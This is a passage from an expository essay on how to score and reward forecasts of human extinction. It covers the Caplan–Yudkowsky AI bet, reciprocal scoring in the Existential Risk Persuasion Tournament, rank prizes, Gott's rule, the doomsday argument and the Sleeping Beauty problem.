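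The advance payment may also be worth less to Ruth if the world is about to end, because she would have little time to spend it. If she thinks this would halve its value, her best report falls from 10% to 5.3%. This error and the one from waiting are in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Bets on the end of the world

People have made real bets with payment in advance. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface then.

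Without interest, Yudkowsky would break even if the world had a 50% chance of ending. But he has the use of the money for about thirteen years. If he could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, he would break even at a 35% chance, and at 5.5%, he would break even if the chance were zero. Caplan noticed this and described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In a comment on the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. He answered that two well-known people were putting their predictions on record.

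Yudkowsky commented that his bet with Caplan didn't necessarily express a strong opinion about the date. Caplan had never lost a public bet, while Yudkowsky had just lost two large ones, so he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world. The bet also doesn't separate AI from other causes. Caplan was willing to bet at the same odds on the world ending for any reason, because he couldn't collect if it ended, whatever the cause.

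In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms, with $250 paid in advance and $500 due in 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years amounts to interest of more than 19% a year, which makes this bet harder to explain as a cheap loan. Someone able to borrow at 2% would need to put the chance of the world ending before repayment at about 46% to accept the bet for the money.

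A bet at fixed odds shows at most that a person's probability is above or below some threshold, while a scoring rule elicits the probability itself. Bets like Caplan's also have a problem with security, because a pessimist who sets aside the money for repayment can't spend it before the end, and one who doesn't may be unable to repay. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€* describes a larger bet of this kind, in which an optimist who put the annual risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million wagered that AI would not kill everyone by the end of 2027. A commenter objected that Colbourn would do better to give the stake to a good cause at once than to lock up twice as much as a guarantee of repayment. With log-score payments, forecasters have this problem only if their forecasts are above 50%. For lower forecasts, the organisers owe the later payment and must set money aside.

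### Rewarding predictions of other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with strong records into separate groups and paying each person more the closer they come to predicting another group's median forecast. Organisers can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question concerns the year 2100.

Under the proposal, forecasters need a reason to look for the truth instead of agreeing on some other number. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could say zero without any thought, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change.

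Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the serious work, and all three expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then match her answer only by doing the work themselves. Organisers try to create this situation by choosing forecasters known for their diligence. They can also keep group membership secret, so that friends in different groups can't agree on an answer.

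This doesn't protect against an error that everyone shares. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other group's median, a forecaster does best by reporting their expected value of that median. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 5% but is sure the others will say 1% should also say 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias in one another. But those records come from ordinary questions, and it is uncertain how far such skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

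Their mathematical model assumes that forecasters' errors are independent. Each forecaster receives a piece of information that is correct on average, so the median comes close to the truth. If everyone's information were instead too optimistic by the same amount, the median would be wrong by that amount and everyone would still earn a high score.

Private knowledge causes a similar difficulty. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language scores better by ignoring it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. The finder would still have to persuade enough of the group to move its median.

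They tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers could be checked. In an online survey, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A control group entered a random prize draw. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale.

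| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring improved the central forecasts as much as Brier scoring did, though it did slightly less well when people had to give a full range. But the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so predicting their answers was an indirect way of predicting those outcomes. With extinction, no group of forecasters gets a reward based on what happens, so the experiment doesn't test the method where people most need it.

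### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 tournament discussed earlier, used reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October. They worked first alone and then in teams, writing out their reasons and revising their forecasts over four stages. The tournament also offered prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

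Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the tournament's organisers, reports that for questions about dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. The reciprocal score depended on their predictions of others' forecasts, so a participant's own probability of extinction had no direct effect on it. This removed the temptation to copy the crowd, but also left no direct reward for reporting one's own belief honestly.

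The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI, best fifth at predicting others | 0.088% | 0.24% |

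The last row may be only weak evidence for low estimates, even though the people who best understood others' opinions were less worried. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting one another, and that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The row also covers just 16 superforecasters and five experts.

People may also assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 article on the tournament that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone with an unusually high forecast will get a poor reciprocal score by assuming that others agree, while someone close to the median can assume the same and do well. The correlation between good scores and low forecasts could therefore arise even if the high forecasts were right.

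The same article notes that the worried participants were extreme in their long-term forecasts but not in their short-term ones. It suggests that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are unlikely to face embarrassing feedback. The pattern would fit the weak incentives, but it would also fit a sincere belief that most of the danger lies further in the future.

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) found that five of 157 participants gave extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and seven of 163 did so for extinction caused by AI. All five in the first group and six of the seven in the second were superforecasters. Under the full log score, each would receive minus infinity if the extinction they had ruled out happened. Grilo supposes that they meant an astronomically small number, which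 is plausible, since they gained nothing by entering zero. After the other forecasts were converted to annual risks, the 95th percentile was about 68,000 times the 5th.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the incentives. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when a survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed views. Nobody had tested this on them. If humanity survives, the scores for a forecast of 5% and one a million times lower will differ by only 0.05 nats, so it would be hard to tell from the scores which wording produced better answers.

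The medians also depend on who took part, and the 6% median comes from an unusual group of experts. According to the comments, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a particular interest in extinction risk.

The short-term questions whose answers were known by 2025 gave neither group a clear overall advantage. On AI, though, the experts came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities that each group had given to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

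| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. This overstates the evidence, because all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in AI. The evidence also concerns AI's abilities, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill everyone.

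Individual participants in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. For extinction, the rule gives a probability of zero, which will score perfectly as long as anyone is alive to check. The rule's success on short-term questions is therefore no reason to trust it about rare disasters.

### Near-term questions and later judges

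*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends combining reciprocal scoring with questions about early warning signs. Experts would choose signs that are closely related to the long-term danger but not to one another, so that each adds new information. Forecasters would get ordinary scores on these signs within a few years. The risk that no one survives to pay them almost disappears over such a short period, since the median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of extinction by 2030 at only 0.01%.

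But an ordinary score rewards honesty only about whether the sign will appear. It gives forecasters no reason to be honest about how likely extinction would be if the sign appeared, which may be where they disagree most. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard", to use with caution when the gold standard, actual outcomes, is unavailable. They would trust it only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict outcomes that people can check.

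Another possibility is to ask people in the future how great the danger was. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign to our survival*, a market on a prediction site, relies on a panel of experts in 2100 to estimate how likely humanity was, at the start of 2024, to survive to 2100.

The experts on the panel will know that humanity survived, so the market corrects their estimate for that knowledge. They give the estimate as two numbers, alpha and beta, which work like counts of successes and failures. The estimated chance of survival is alpha divided by the sum of the two. The market subtracts one from alpha to remove the success the experts have just seen. If they choose 4 and 1, for instance, their estimate of 80% becomes 75%.

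This correction isn't enough if the experts learn about the dangers in other ways. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the century's dangers give extinction a probability of 90%, and a 50% chance that they give it 10%. The total risk is 50%, but if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance that the dangers were milder. By 2100 the experts may know exactly how dangerous the century was, in which case their alpha and beta would be very large and subtracting one would make almost no difference. Someone predicting their answer should expect them to report an average risk of 18%, far below the true 50%. The market would reward honest predictions of the panel's answer, but the panel exists only in futures where people survived, which tend to be safer.

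In this example, the problem is solved if forecasters predict the average of 1/s instead of the average of s, where s is the survival chance that the expert panel reports. Given survival, there is a 10% chance that 1/s is 10 and a 90% chance that it is about 1.11, so the average is 2. Dividing one by this average gives the correct survival chance of 50%. The method depends heavily on rare cases in which the panel concludes that humanity was very lucky, and it fails if the panel doesn't know the true chance.

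Forecasters have also suggested a shorter chain. People would predict what probability forecasters will give in five years to extinction by 2100, and those forecasters would predict the next group's answer. Again, each group exists only if people survive. If the total risk is 6% and the risk in the first five years is 1%, the expected forecast among survivors is about 5.1%. The organisers would have to ask about the first five years separately and pay for those answers in advance.

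### Prizes for the highest ranks

Organisers who solve all these problems can still reward dishonest forecasts if they give prizes only for the best scores. Suppose twenty forecasters believe that a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting this year. The best log score wins $1,000, and ties share the prize. If all twenty say 10%, each can expect $50. If one of them says 9% instead, that person wins the whole prize if the volcano doesn't erupt, and so can expect $900.

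The other forecasters have the same incentive, so they may all undercut one another. If the other nineteen end up at the lowest permitted forecast, joining them is worth $50, while any higher forecast is worth $100, because it wins alone if the volcano erupts. The log score is still proper. A forecaster who believes 10% but reports 9% lowers their expected score by 0.0006 nats, but the prize goes to the highest scorer, regardless of the margin.

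Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest in which a perfectly informed forecaster competed against 30 others on five questions about quantities, scored by the rule Metaculus used at the time. Honest forecasts gave the forecaster a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three. Distorting one forecast raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less, because luck matters less in a longer contest.

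Rank prizes work even less well for extinction questions, because a prize awarded after humanity survives goes to whoever gave the lowest forecast. A lottery would preserve the incentive to be honest. Each of the twenty forecasters could have a chance of winning that rises linearly with their own score, up to one in twenty for a perfect score, and the organisers would keep the prize if nobody won. Forecasters would then have the best chance of winning if they maximised their expected score. For extinction questions, the organisers could hold one lottery in advance and another if humanity survives, dividing the chances between them in the same way as the cash payments.

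## Is a doomsday prediction good because most people who make it would be right?

Some people defend predictions of human extinction by arguing that if everyone in history made the same kind of prediction, most of them would be right, so anyone who makes it today is probably right too. One version concerns how long things last, and another concerns how many people will ever live. Both rely on calibration across a very large group of people, most of whom know different things from a person alive today.

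### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. Caves (2000) quotes his account in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Nothing was special about the date of the visit, so Gott thought there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past at the start of that period and a third as long at the end. He therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

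Gott published a general version in 1993. Suppose a thing lasts T years in total and someone observes it at age t. If the moment of observation is random, the fraction t/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least Y times its present age again if T is at least (1 + Y)t, which means that t/T is at most 1/(1 + Y). Therefore

P(future ≥ Y × present age) = 1/(1 + Y).

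Gott argued that a thing has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a 95% chance of lasting another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so he gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

These intervals are right for the stated share of observers. If a new visitor had come to the Wall on each day of its 28 years and made Gott's 50% prediction, half of them would have been right. A visitor who came when the Wall was t years old would have predicted a total life of between 4t/3 and 4t years, which is correct if t is between 7 and 21. Earlier visitors would have expected the Wall to fall too soon, and later ones would have expected it to last too long. The same would be true of a wall that stood for a week or a thousand years, so the rule is calibrated over all visitors even if they know nothing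 about walls.

### The score of the Berlin Wall forecast

Gott's rule gives a full probability distribution for when a thing will end. The chance that a thing of age t survives another u years is t/(t + u), and the probability density for its ending at that point is t/(t + u)². For the Wall, with t = 8 and u = 20, the density is 8/28², or about 0.0102 per year, which gives a log score of −4.58.

Another forecaster might have given the Wall the same chance of falling every year and expected it to last another 30 years on average. This exponential forecast had a density of 0.0171 in the year the Wall fell, 1.7 times Gott's, and scores −4.07. But the 30-year average was chosen for this example in hindsight. Any exponential forecast with an average between about 8 and 75 years would have beaten Gott's, while one with an average of 5 years would have done worse, scoring −5.61. The comparison only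 illustrates how information about the Wall could have led to a better score.

Caves gives an example that allows a fairer comparison because the real chances are known. A certain kind of excited atom decays after 20 minutes on average, and its age makes no difference to how much longer it will last. Someone finds one that is 15 minutes old. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting another hour, but the real chance is 5%.

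If people find many such atoms at random moments, Gott's intervals will still contain the stated share of the decay times. But his forecasts will score, on average, 0.42 nats less per atom than the forecasts of someone who knows the 20-minute average. After six atoms, the informed forecaster's average lead is 2.5 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1. Gott's rule, like Ella's daily forecast of a 30% chance of rain, is calibrated but leaves out useful information.

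### What changes once the age is known

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts the rule for a thing whose age the observer doesn't know. But in that case it gives no date. Once observers know the age, they should compare the thing with others that have reached the same age. If Π(t) is the share of such things that survive to age t, the chance of lasting Y times as long again is

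Π((1 + Y)t) / Π(t).

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t. In that case, half of the things that reach any given age also reach twice that age, and the density of lifetimes is proportional to 1/T², so there is no typical lifetime. Caves considers Gott's rule the best available when nobody can identify any relevant time scale, but most things have one. Human lifespans have a typical length, for example, so a woman who has just turned 50 has less than a 50% chance of reaching 100.

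In 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his university department. Six were over ten, and Gott's rule gave each a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. Gott could expect to win $3,000 by his own rule. He declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list.

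All six dogs died before reaching twice their age. Giving each a 50% chance of reaching it scores −4.16 in total, while giving each a 1% chance scores −0.06, a likelihood ratio of about 60 in favor of the 1% forecasts. Gott was right about the whole list, since about half of any such group of dogs will be in the first half of their lives. But an owner who knows their dog is twelve needs a forecast for a twelve-year-old dog rather than a random one.

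Gott said that the rule couldn't predict the length of a marriage from the wedding day, because guests are there to see it begin, or the future of the Universe, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, adds that people should not ignore what else they know. Someone with explosives in a truck and a plan to destroy Stonehenge tonight shouldn't expect it to last another year just because it is thousands of years old. We also know a lot about the dangers facing humanity.

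Gott's rule can still work well when the density of lifetimes falls roughly as 1/T². Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, examined Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Among shows that ran longer than about 100 days, the density of running times fell roughly as 1/T^1.7, which helps explain why many of Gott's predictions about plays succeeded. The rule did worse for new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but in Olum's data only 78% of such shows did.

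For humanity, the answer also depends on whether one counts years or births. Bostrom applies the rule to the number of people born, because most people have lived in the later, more crowded part of history. Applied to years, the rule implies a chance of about 1 in 200,000 that humanity will end in the next year. With about 117 billion births so far and 130 million more each year, counting births raises that chance to about 1 in 900, close to Simon's hazard rate of 0.1%.

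### The doomsday argument

A more careful argument starts from birth rank, a person's place in the order in which all humans are born. Bostrom credits the physicist Brandon Carter with discovering it and the philosopher John Leslie with first explaining it clearly in print, in 1989. A baby born today has a birth rank near 117 billion. (Older papers use figures of 60 or 70 billion.)

Bostrom explains the reasoning with two urns. One contains ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone chooses an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and finds that it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the first urn and one in a million from the second, so it almost certainly came from the first.

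Suppose that humanity will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, and that the two totals are equally likely before anyone considers birth ranks. If we treat ourselves as random members of humanity, a rank of 117 billion has a probability of 1 in 200 billion under the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion under the larger. The likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1, so the probability of the smaller total rises to 99.9%.

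The doomsday argument raises the probability that the total number of humans who will ever live is small, but the result depends on the starting probability. In Bostrom's example, someone who starts by giving the smaller total a 5% probability ends at about 98%. Someone who started at one in a million would end at only 0.1%. Leslie hoped that people persuaded by the argument would work harder to reduce the dangers.

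Assuming only two possible totals makes the conclusion look more alarming. *Reasoning about doom* (Schwarz, 2024) instead starts with every total up to 10¹⁰⁰ being equally likely. The same reasoning then makes a total of 200 billion 1,000 times as likely as one of 200 trillion, but there are far more large totals than small ones, so the chance that the final total is less than ten times today's is only about 1%. This starting point isn't realistic either, but it shows how much the result depends on what people believe before they consider their birth rank.

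Schwarz prefers an example with two real possibilities. In it, people have built a device that will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. Nobody has measured the digit. By the doomsday argument, people could conclude from their early birth rank that the digit is almost certainly even, which seems absurd.

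The doomsday argument can also be called calibrated. Suppose that everyone who ever lives predicts that the total number of people will be less than 20 times their own birth rank. Whatever the total is, 95% of them will be right. If it is 200 billion, only the first 10 billion people will be wrong. If it is 200 trillion, the first 10 trillion will be wrong, including everyone born so far. Everyone who knows what we know is right in the first case and wrong in the second, so it doesn't help them that most people, with different birth ranks, would be right.

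### Adding up everyone's scores

The two totals can be treated as two possible worlds, in which people use the same method to make forecasts. Let q be the probability that the person with rank 117 billion gives to the smaller total. There is exactly one such person in each world. If we add up the scores of everyone with that rank, the expected sum is

½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = ½. Knowing the birth rank leaves the odds even.

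We could instead average the scores of all the people in each world. The same person's score then makes up one 200-billionth of the average in the small world and one 200-trillionth in the large one. The part of the expected average that depends on q is

½ × ln q / (200 billion) + ½ × ln(1 − q) / (200 trillion).

The first term has 1,000 times the weight of the second, so the best report is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, which is the probability that follows from the doomsday argument.

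The table compares the two forecasts if each of the first 200 billion people makes them. Anyone born later knows that the larger total is correct, so they get a perfect score.

| Probability given to the smaller total | Expected average score of everyone | Expected score of the person with rank 117 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.35 | −0.69 |
| 99.9% | −0.004 | −3.45 |

In the large world, 200 billion people make a terrible forecast by saying 99.9%, but they are only one in every thousand people, so their scores hardly affect the average. The forecast does very well on average because almost everyone it would mislead is in this tiny minority. If the world is large, the minority includes everyone with our birth rank.

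In *Solving the Doomsday argument*, Armstrong traces the same two answers to a difference in what is counted. Imagine running the history of the universe many times, with half the histories ending in the small total. Half of the people with our birth rank then live in small histories. But suppose a time traveller picks one person at random from each history. Among the histories in which that person has our birth rank, about 99.9% are small, so being picked would be bad news for us. Armstrong concludes that the doomsday argument fails in the ordinary case, where nobody has picked us.

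### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have argued over the same choice in a much smaller example. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

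Kierland and Monton showed in 2005 that the answer depends on how we combine her Brier scores. The result holds for every strictly proper score. If she says q whenever she wakes, and S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) are her scores for heads and tails, the expected sum is

½ S(q, 1) + ½ × 2 S(q, 0) = 1.5 × [⅓ S(q, 1) + ⅔ S(q, 0)].

The expression in brackets is the expected score of someone who believes that heads has a probability of one third, so one third is the best report. If we average the two scores after tails, the factor of 2 disappears and the best report is one half.

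Philosophers call the two camps "thirders" and "halfers". The thirders' answer is calibrated across awakenings, and the halfers' across experiments. If researchers repeat the experiment 1,000 times, they wake Beauty about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails. About a third of the awakenings therefore follow heads, although the coin lands heads in about half of the experiments.

Hearing that it is Monday is like learning one's birth rank, because there is one Monday awakening whichever way the coin lands, just as each world has one person with rank 117 billion. The table gives the best reports under the two methods.

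| Forecast | Scores added | Scores averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, on waking | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Heads, after hearing that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Smaller total, birth rank unknown | 0.1% | 50% |
| Smaller total, birth rank 117 billion | 50% | 99.9% |

People who add up the scores first favour tails or the larger total, which cancels the effect of what they learn later. People who average the scores start at even odds and then move towards heads or the smaller total. Some philosophers, called double halfers, give heads a probability of one half both before and after Beauty hears that it is Monday. Bostrom defended a view of this kind in 2007. He had already written that he thought the doomsday argument ultimately failed, although he considered it unrefuted and rejected many of the usual objections.

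### The case for adding

Olum defends adding with a case in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Before looking at their room number, people should give tails a probability of 99%, because 1,000 people would be correct if they guessed tails and only ten if they guessed heads. Someone who then finds they are in one of the first ten rooms should return to 50%.

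An opponent can reply that we already know we exist, so there is no reason to favour tails at the start. Olum compares two experiments. In the first, a researcher randomly picks people from a large pool, ten if a coin lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, and everyone agrees that being picked is evidence for tails. In the second, the researcher has promised to include you whichever way the coin lands, so being picked isn't evidence for either result. But the researcher can make that promise to at most ten people, because only ten take part if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, at least 990 of the participants had no such promise. Olum thinks the first experiment is the better comparison because it treats everyone alike.

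Averaging also has strange consequences when people can affect the size of the future population. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would cause great damage but not kill everyone. People resolve to colonise space if it explodes and to stay on Earth if it doesn't. If colonisation would multiply the total number of people by 1,000, the doomsday argument reduces the chance of an explosion from 90% to about 1%, so just making the plan would seem to make the explosion unlikely.

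Adding up scores also leads to a strange preference for theories that imply more observers. If two theories of the Universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, someone who adds up scores should be almost certain of that one before anyone does an experiment. Bostrom calls this person the presumptuous philosopher. Olum accepts the conclusion, but suggests that theories involving enormous numbers might deserve a lower probability to begin with.

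### The case for averaging

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends averaging the scores of copies rather than adding them up. In one example, a machine will scan Fred while he sleeps, destroy his body and rebuild him on one moon or on two, depending on a coin toss. If we add up the scores of everyone who wakes, Fred's confidence that there are two copies should rise from one half to two thirds overnight, although he has learned nothing unexpected. Adding up scores also implies that people who are unsure whether the universe constantly splits into copies should grow ever more confident that it does, just by waiting.

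Schwarz also objects that adding up scores can make the number of believers matter more than their accuracy. Under the log score, one person who gives the truth 50% scores −0.69, and 100 people who give it 99% score −1.01 in total, so the one poorly informed person counts as the better result. If we added a constant to every score to make them positive, the larger group would have the higher total however inaccurate its members were. This is a good objection to using the sum to compare populations, but it matters less for choosing a forecast, since neither Beauty nor Fred can change how many people there will be.

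He grants that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports one third, but he claims that someone who may lose information should also be guided by what they believed before. This defence is hard to apply to human history, because there was nobody before the first human whose beliefs the rest of us could have inherited.

Ackermans's reply, *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026), shows that Schwarz's method depends on details that seem irrelevant. Schwarz averages over every occasion on which Beauty's beliefs come directly from her Sunday beliefs. In his version of the story, she loses her memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails. In the philosopher David Lewis's version, she loses it either way. After heads, she wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday, which adds an occasion to the average and halves the weight of her Monday score. Her best report becomes one third. In Adam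 Elga's original version, where she also forgets Tuesday, it becomes three sevenths.

Ackermans then imagines that after tails Beauty wakes on a million days but learns the date on all of them except Monday and Tuesday. On those two days, she is in the same position as before. But the scores from those days now make up a tiny part of the average after tails, so under this method she should give heads a probability of about 99.9998%. Ackermans suggests averaging only over the awakenings that she can't tell apart, which restores one half in every version. But if Beauty also counts the accuracy of her beliefs after she hears that it is Monday, her best report under the Brier score falls to about 42%.

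The doomsday argument has a similar difficulty, because its result depends on how many people live on other planets. Suppose there are 200 trillion of them, whatever happens on Earth, and we include them in the average. The smaller human total then gets a probability of 67% instead of 99.9%, and this approaches 50% as the number of aliens grows. Bostrom argued that sufficiently similar aliens should count. Olum objects that civilisations we could never contact should make no difference to our chances of survival. Olum's objection seems right, and it is a stronger reason to doubt averaging than the alarming conclusion is.

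### Why propriety cannot choose

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks what Beauty should do, without saying whether one half or one third is correct. Each time she wakes, she is offered a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings across awakenings, she should pay up to 67p, because she wins twice if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her average winnings, she should pay up to 50p.

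He treats doomsday the same way. Suppose someone wants to raise the average welfare of all people and can choose between getting £1 if humanity survives to become very numerous and getting £1 if an unrelated, equally probable event happens. They should choose the unrelated event, because £1 raises the average more if humanity ends early and there are fewer people. This looks like a bet on doom, but it follows from caring about the average, not from any special knowledge of the danger.

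A strictly proper score cannot show whether to add or average. The two methods give different weights to a forecaster's scores in the two worlds, and under any strictly proper score, the best forecast is the probability that matches those weights. Putting extra weight on disasters also changes the best forecast, but forecasters then know that their real belief is lower than the probability they report, whereas in the doomsday case people disagree about what the real belief should be.

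Logarithmic scoring rewards honesty, but that doesn't show which prediction is better either. Forecasters expect their best score from stating the probability they believe, which is 99.9% for someone who accepts the doomsday argument and 50% for someone who thinks the odds are even.

Adding the scores of people with the same birth rank seems the more relevant way to judge a forecast that a particular person makes today. Each possible future contains that forecast once, and the scores of people born trillions of births later have little bearing on it. Supporters of averaging can still argue that the two futures were no longer equally likely once the forecaster took their own birth rank into account.

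At the present rate, the 200 billionth person will be born in about 640 years. If births continue after that, a forecast that gave a 50% chance to a total of 200 billion will have assigned about 500 times as much probability to the actual outcome as a doomsday forecast that gave it 99.9%. If humanity ends with that person, the doomsday forecast will have assigned only about twice as much probability to the outcome as the 50% forecast.
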